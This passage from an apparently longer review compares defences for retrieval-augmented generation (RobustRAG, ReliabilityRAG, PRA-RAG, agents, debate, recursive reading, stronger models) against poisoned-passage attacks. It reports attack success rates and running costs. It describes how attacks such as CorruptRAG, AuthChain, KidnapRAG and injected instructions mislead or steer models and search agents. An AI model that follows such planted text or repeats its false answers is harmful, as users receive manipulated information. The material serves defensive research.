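PRA-RAG almost never gave the attacker's answer. Under attack, it was more accurate than RobustRAG on all three datasets with Vicuna-7B. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was more accurate on all three, by 19 points on HotpotQA, although Tan and colleagues say that PRA-RAG had the highest accuracy in every setting. They designed PRA-RAG to resist false evidence and did not focus on injected instructions.

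The title calls the method "provably robust", but the proof limits only how far the averaged vector can move. It doesn't show that the answer stays correct, since even a small movement might change the model's response. The limit is also loose, averaging 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG. The researchers also have to assume that hostile and clean subsets lie apart in the vector space to conclude that the central subset is clean. An attacker can work against that assumption by copying most of a genuine passage.

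### The cost in time

Keyword aggregation with ten passages needs eleven model calls instead of one, but it doesn't take eleven times as long. Each call processes a single passage, and the separate calls can run at the same time. With Mistral-7B on one A100 graphics processor, Xiang and colleagues measured these times per question:

| Task | Concatenating RAG | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
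| Short answers, one worked example in the prompt | 0.44 s | 1.22 s | 0.51 s |
| Short answers, four worked examples | 0.46 s | 1.68 s | 1.32 s |
| Biographies, one worked example | 7.69 s | 14.90 s | 9.62 s |

RobustRAG therefore took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The worked examples add a lot of time because the system repeats them in every call. The researchers suggest training the model so that it doesn't need examples, or processing the shared part of the prompt only once.

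ReliabilityRAG had a similar delay with ten passages, taking 0.61 seconds with Mistral-7B compared with 0.17 for concatenating RAG. Shen and colleagues argue that less than a second matters little in systems that already spend several seconds on reasoning. That argument is fair for a research assistant, but a search engine that answers millions of questions would also have to pay for the extra computation.

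These times depend heavily on the implementation. Tan and colleagues measured 27 seconds per question for RobustRAG and 6 for PRA-RAG, also on A100 processors. They may have run RobustRAG's calls one after another, which would make the comparison unfair to RobustRAG. PRA-RAG slows down sharply as the number of subsets grows. With 16 passages, it took 68 seconds on Natural Questions, but about 11 seconds when it sampled 200 subsets.

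Another limitation of decoding aggregation is that it needs the probabilities for every token from every group. The researchers could get these from GPT-3.5 only by making a new call for each token, which they considered too expensive, so they tested only keyword aggregation on that model.

### Questions that need several passages

Separate calls can prevent the model from connecting facts. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, the model can't work out from either alone where the film's director was born. Choudhary and colleagues make this objection and report that, in every HotpotQA setting, attacks succeeded less often against their attention filter than against keyword aggregation.

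Xiang and colleagues accept this limitation, since they designed and tested RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer. They suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. In the example, the system would first ask who directed the film and then where that person was born. They haven't tested this, and if the first answer were wrong, the system would look up the wrong person's birthplace. Larger groups could also help, but only if the two passages end up in the same group.

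Tests on HotpotQA by Tan and colleagues only partly support the objection. Keyword aggregation lowered clean accuracy from 55% to 44% with Vicuna-7B but raised it from 55% to 57% with Mistral-7B. Perhaps the model can find the answers to many of the questions in one passage or guess them from memory.

ReliabilityRAG joins the selected passages for the final call, but by then it may have dropped one needed for the answer. If the model outputs "I don't know" when given the film passage alone, the system removes that passage. Shen and colleagues didn't test multi-hop questions. They suggest replacing this filter with a relevance score, which might keep such passages.

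### Long answers

Keywords are a poor summary of a long text. Xiang and colleagues asked models to write short biographies and had GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100. Without an attack, Mistral-7B's score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with keyword aggregation and to 71.2 with the more permissive form of decoding aggregation, which sets η to 1. Under an injected instruction, the model scored 29.0 with no defense, 64.8 with keyword aggregation and 69.8 with decoding aggregation. Decoding aggregation therefore worked better for long text, though the researchers leave further improvement to future work.

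ReliabilityRAG largely avoided this loss of quality because its final call to the model includes whole passages. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, its biographies scored 80.1, while those from concatenating RAG scored 81.0 and those from keyword aggregation scored 61.2. When the last passage contained an injected instruction, ReliabilityRAG scored 79.0 and concatenating RAG scored 9.8. But Shen and colleagues note that their attacks on biographies were fairly short, and that contradiction detectors may work less well on texts of several paragraphs because they are usually trained on pairs of sentences.

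Choosing the largest consistent set also means that when honest sources disagree, ReliabilityRAG can discard a legitimate minority view just as it would a false claim. Shen and colleagues suggest that the system could find several large sets and summarise each view, or ask the user what they meant.

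## Agents, debate and stronger models

RobustRAG limits how far each passage can change the answer. Other designs instead give the model more chances to check a claim, for example by searching again or reading far more text. Korn compared three of these designs with concatenating RAG, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for every model call. A developer could also keep concatenating the passages and switch to a stronger model.

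### Four designs with one model

For each of Korn's 921 questions from Natural Questions, at least one of the ten passages retrieved without an attack came from a document with the correct answer. The attacker then added one hostile passage per question. The four designs work as follows:

- Concatenating RAG has ten passages in its prompt.
- The agent has a search tool that returns ten passages and another tool that opens a particular document. The model reads the results, then either searches again in different words or answers.
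- The debate system, a version of MADAM-RAG, gives each of ten passages to a separate debater (a model call that sees only that passage). The debaters answer, read one another's answers and may change their own over several rounds. A final call, the aggregator, writes the answer from the transcript.
- The recursive language model starts from the top 100 passages and loads every passage of the Wikipedia articles they come from, typically about 2,600 in all. This text stays outside the prompt, in a programming environment. The model writes code to search and filter it, and makes further model calls on the parts it selects.

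The table shows how often each attack succeeded on questions that the design answered correctly without an attack. For the plain false passage, it also excludes questions where the passage never reached the system. CorruptRAG's text, which describes the correct answer as outdated, reached all four designs almost every time.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Success of a plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG |
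|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenating RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive reading | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Under CorruptRAG, the difference between the agent and the debate system could be due to chance, but the other gaps are too large for that. The figure for concatenating RAG also looks reliable. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 83% for the same attack and model, although they retrieved five passages instead of ten and scored the responses differently.

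### Wrong answers and undecided ones

Korn's attack success rate counts responses that present both answers without choosing between them as successes. This affects the debate system most. Over all 921 questions, Korn counts 478 successful CorruptRAG attacks on it but only 14 wrong answers. The next table divides the responses under CorruptRAG by type. The correct share is the remainder after subtracting the three categories Korn reports.

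| Design | Correct | Both answers, no choice | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenating RAG | 16.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% | 72.5% |
| Agent | 51.5% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 29.3% |
| Debate | 26.9% | 52.2% | 19.4% | 1.5% |
| Recursive reading | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 29.2% |

The agent gave wrong answers on 270 questions and the recursive model on 269. The recursive model has the lower attack success rate of the two because it rarely left a question undecided. These counts show far fewer wrong answers for the debate system, although Korn writes that the recursive model had the smallest share. Which design is safest therefore depends on how much of a problem an undecided response is. A person who sees both answers can look further, but software that needs a single value can't use an undecided response.

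GPT-5-mini also classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 384. But only about 48.5% of the responses it classified as giving the correct answer and warning about contradictory sources belonged in that category. It put 21.6% of the debate system's responses and 7.5% of those from concatenating RAG in this category, and Korn estimates the true rates at about 10–11% and 3–4%. Most of the misclassified responses gave the correct answer without a warning, so the errors have little effect on accuracy or attack success. They do weaken the case that debate is good at exposing contradictions, as does the fact that GPT-5-mini put 17% of debate responses in this category when there was no hostile passage.

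### Searching again

Each search puts ten passages into the model's context together, just as concatenating RAG does, and the CorruptRAG passage was nearly always among the first ten. The agent's advantage therefore can't come from separating the passages. But the agent can look for more evidence before it answers, and Korn suggests that this works like an implicit majority vote, because a reworded search may find other sources that support the correct answer. That would fit the earlier finding that passages stating the correct answer help far more than extra passages from the same search. However, Korn did not test an agent limited to one search, so the different prompt or additional reasoning may account for some of the gain.

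Korn also argues that the search loop amplifies CorruptRAG's wording, but the evidence for this is weak. Phrases such as "outdated" and "latest data" appeared in 63% of the agent's wrong answers and 34% of those from concatenating RAG. The agent gave far fewer wrong answers, though, so the phrases appeared in about 170 of its responses and 227 from concatenating RAG. The agent also tends to describe its search in its answer, which leaves more room for such phrases.

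Searching repeatedly does not always help. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, CorruptRAG succeeded on 87% of questions against IRCoT, a system that retrieves and answers in a loop, and on 88% against simple RAG. IRCoT stops as soon as its response contains an answer. Nearly all of the five passages retrieved in this test were hostile, so the first response would usually contain the attacker's answer and end the search. Korn's agent had honest passages in its first results and could keep searching after finding a possible answer.

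The same benchmark includes FLARE, which answers from memory first and retrieves passages only if the model assigns its own answer a low probability. CorruptRAG succeeded against FLARE on only 12% of questions, and accuracy under attack was 64%. FLARE avoids the adversarial passages because it often retrieves nothing, but this doesn't help with questions about recent news, which the model can't answer from memory.

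Research agents, which search many times and then write a report, can also accept a false answer too early. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks in which no honest document states the correct answer directly, so the agent has to work it out from two separate chains of records. Adding one plausible document that directly stated a false answer lowered a GPT-5.4 agent's accuracy by 48 points. Agents that adopted the false answer had searched for less time and covered fewer records. The task is harder than Korn's, where an honest document usually stated the correct answer as plainly as the hostile document stated the false one.

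Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents one credible-looking but misleading document. They tested two open systems, each with three language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. On average, the share of reports endorsing the false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. Other models consistently recognised the same material as misleading when asked to verify it. The agents' underlying models may therefore be able to detect such a document but fail to check it during a long task. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

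### New openings for attackers

Each additional search may also bring in a hostile passage, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, points out. If every search has an independent chance p of returning one, the chance of meeting at least one in n searches is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each search independently had a 10% chance of retrieving the hostile passage, five searches would have a 41% chance of retrieving it at least once. Korn's experiment with CorruptRAG could not show this effect because the hostile passage was nearly always in the first results.

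The same popular pages come up repeatedly in real searches, so the searches are not independent. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined 176 questions on 11 topics. Three open research agents retrieved 17–23% of their pages from sites where users write the content. An attacker who adds text to one such page can influence reports on a group of related questions without predicting the exact searches.

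Attackers can also try to steer an agent's searches. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses several documents. The first matches the agent's original search and directs the agent to an obscure topic that only the attacker has written about. Later documents keep the agent on that topic, and the last one supplies the attacker's response. The attacker doesn't need access to the model but does need to see the agent's search queries, which some commercial products display.

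The attack succeeded in 23% to 78% of cases across four open models and three sets of multi-hop questions, while PoisonedRAG succeeded in at most 10%. Choi and colleagues used the same harmful response as the target for every question, and a plausible wrong answer would probably be easier to induce, so PoisonedRAG's low rate doesn't show that agents are nearly immune to ordinary false evidence. PoisonedRAG also caused errors that its success rate doesn't count. With Llama-3.3-70B on HotpotQA, it produced the attacker's response only 8% of the time but lowered accuracy from 75% to 56%.

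### What debate adds to separation

In the first round of a debate, one hostile passage can change only one of ten answers, as in RobustRAG. This limit disappears when the debaters start reading what the others concluded. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), which introduced MADAM-RAG, defines the later rounds as

rᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = L(q, dᵢ, y⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, e⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

Here rᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the response of debater i in round t, L is the language model, q is the question, dᵢ is the debater's own passage, and y and e are the aggregator's answer and explanation from the previous round. If the aggregator accepts the attacker's claim or merely repeats it, every debater reads it in the next round. In Korn's version, the debaters read one another's answers directly, so the claim reaches them even without the aggregator. Neither version limits the attacker's influence on the final answer.

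Separating the passages still seems to have removed the advantage of CorruptRAG's wording. When the hostile passage was among the ten, CorruptRAG succeeded on 51.9% of all questions and the plain false passage on 53.2%. A claim that other sources are outdated may work best on a model that reads those sources alongside it, and a debater doesn't. Korn similarly suggests that debate filters out persuasive language. But debate did not make the system good at choosing the correct answer.

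One reason may be that too few of the retrieved documents support the correct answer. Korn describes nine of the ten debaters as holding correct documents, but the way the questions were selected guarantees only that at least one does. Zhang and colleagues found that for most of their Natural Questions queries, only one of the top five passages supported the correct answer. If one debater argues for Everest, one argues for Fuji and the other eight have nothing relevant to report, neither answer has a majority.

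These results are a poor guide to debate in general, because Korn's version often failed even without an attack. On 29.6% of clean questions it gave several answers without choosing one, and on 11.7% it gave no answer. The original system used different models and showed its debaters a summary between rounds, while Korn followed the published code, which passes on the raw answers. Because the debaters ran one after another, the debate system used 259 of the study's 359 hours of computation, or more than five minutes per question.

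### Reading whole articles

Recursive reading was the most accurate design under attack, but Korn's experiment can't show why. The adversarial passage was one of about 2,600 instead of one of ten, and the model also processed the text differently, so either difference could have improved accuracy.

Korn argues that dilution isn't the whole explanation. The attack usually failed even though the plain false passage was in the recursive model's text for 94.5% of questions, compared with about 61.5% of the initial retrievals in the other designs. This is weak evidence, because the model uses code to choose what to read and may never have opened that passage. Tests in which dilution failed also used lower-ranked search results, which often don't answer the question, whereas whole articles may state the correct answer several times.

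A fair test would give the same text to an ordinary model in one prompt, but for about 90% of the questions the text exceeds GPT-5-mini's limit of 128,000 tokens. Korn proposes using a model with a million-token limit, or running concatenating RAG with 10, 50 and then 100 passages to see how much the extra text helps.

The protection is slow, with a median response time of 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for concatenating RAG. The attacker also did not adapt to any of the designs. Someone who knew that a system used recursive reading could write text aimed at its code, so Korn treats the measured success rates as lower bounds.

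### Whether a stronger model is enough

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared four cheaper models with four they call frontier models. They tested each in a system that concatenates five passages, one of them hostile. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over three datasets. The AuthChain attack supports the false answer with invented experts or institutions.

| Attack | Cheaper models | Frontier models | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
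|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 55% | 43% | 54% | 41% |
| AuthChain | 74% | 49% | 63% | 38% |
| CorruptRAG | 77% | 65% | 84% | 79% |
| DenialRAG | 84% | 53% | 69% | 40% |
| Injected instruction | 78% | 58% | 94% | 55% |

Every attack did worse against the frontier group, but the group average is misleading for CorruptRAG because DeepSeek-V4-flash and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lower it. The two newest OpenAI models in the test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, were both more vulnerable to CorruptRAG than the cheaper models were on average. GPT-5.5 resisted invented authorities and open denials much better, so progress seems to depend on the kind of false evidence.

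*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) also found little benefit from a stronger model. When all the passages were false, GPT-4o abandoned an answer it had known in 56.8% of cases and Llama-3.1 in 56.3%. For both models, the rate rose with the share of false passages.

Better models help attackers too. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions when GPT-4o-mini both wrote the hostile passages and answered the questions. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, the rate rose to 84%, whether GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 answered the questions. As in the original PoisonedRAG tests, the prompts contained almost no honest text.

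### The resistance of Claude

The benchmark covers 13 attacks and 7 defences, and its main comparison includes ten models. All ten were vulnerable, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted attacks markedly better than the others, especially those meant to produce an answer the attacker had chosen. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can train a model to withstand hostile context, though they did not establish what caused the difference.

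Claude did not keep its lead in the other tests. In one, the system rewrote the last question of a five-turn conversation to include the context it needed, then answered it. CorruptRAG succeeded 36% of the time with Claude and 32% with GPT-4.1. Claude was correct only 14% of the time, so half of its responses gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. GPT-4.1-mini gave the attacker's answer more often, 42% of the time, but was correct 41% of the time. An instruction to refuse worked on Claude for 80% of questions, the highest rate among the seven models in this test. A model may therefore give the attacker's answer less often partly because it declines more readily.

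In a test of agents that retrieve earlier solutions from a memory database, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 47% of questions with Claude, 40% with GPT-4o-mini and 25% with GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resistance in 2025 can't show how current Claude models respond to one false passage among several accurate ones, because the model is now old. The comparison by Zhurekbay and colleagues can't show this either, because it includes no Claude or Gemini models.

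The benchmark's most effective defence, TrustRAG, also relied heavily on what the model had learned in training. On Natural Questions, it reduced CorruptRAG's success from 88% to 4%, with an accuracy of 70%, compared with 82% for the undefended system without an attack. In the logs, TrustRAG often removed all five passages, even when none was adversarial, so the model had to answer without them. A stronger model may have learned more facts in training, but not those that exist only in a company's own files.

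### The same model without a joined prompt

Zhurekbay and colleagues also ran RobustRAG on six of their models, which gives a more direct comparison than Korn's designs. With GPT-5-mini on Natural Questions, RobustRAG reduced CorruptRAG's success from 83% to 15%, a lower rate than Korn measured for recursive reading. With GPT-5.2, it reduced the attack's success from 82% to 20% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 33% on HotpotQA. Changing how the system used the passages made a much larger difference than replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2.

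With RobustRAG, success rates hardly depended on the attack. For GPT-5-mini on Natural Questions, all five attacks succeeded 12% to 16% of the time, compared with 50% to 84% without a defence. Some of the remaining successes may be responses that would have mentioned the false answer even without an attack. The results also don't measure how many useful answers RobustRAG preserved.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of concatenation on current models. Korn's designs differ in the number of model calls and often in the amount of text. RobustRAG changes both how the model reads the passages and how the system combines the answers. Sparse Document Attention comes closest because it changes only which tokens can attend to one another, but Dekel and colleagues tested it on open models with at most 70 billion parameters.
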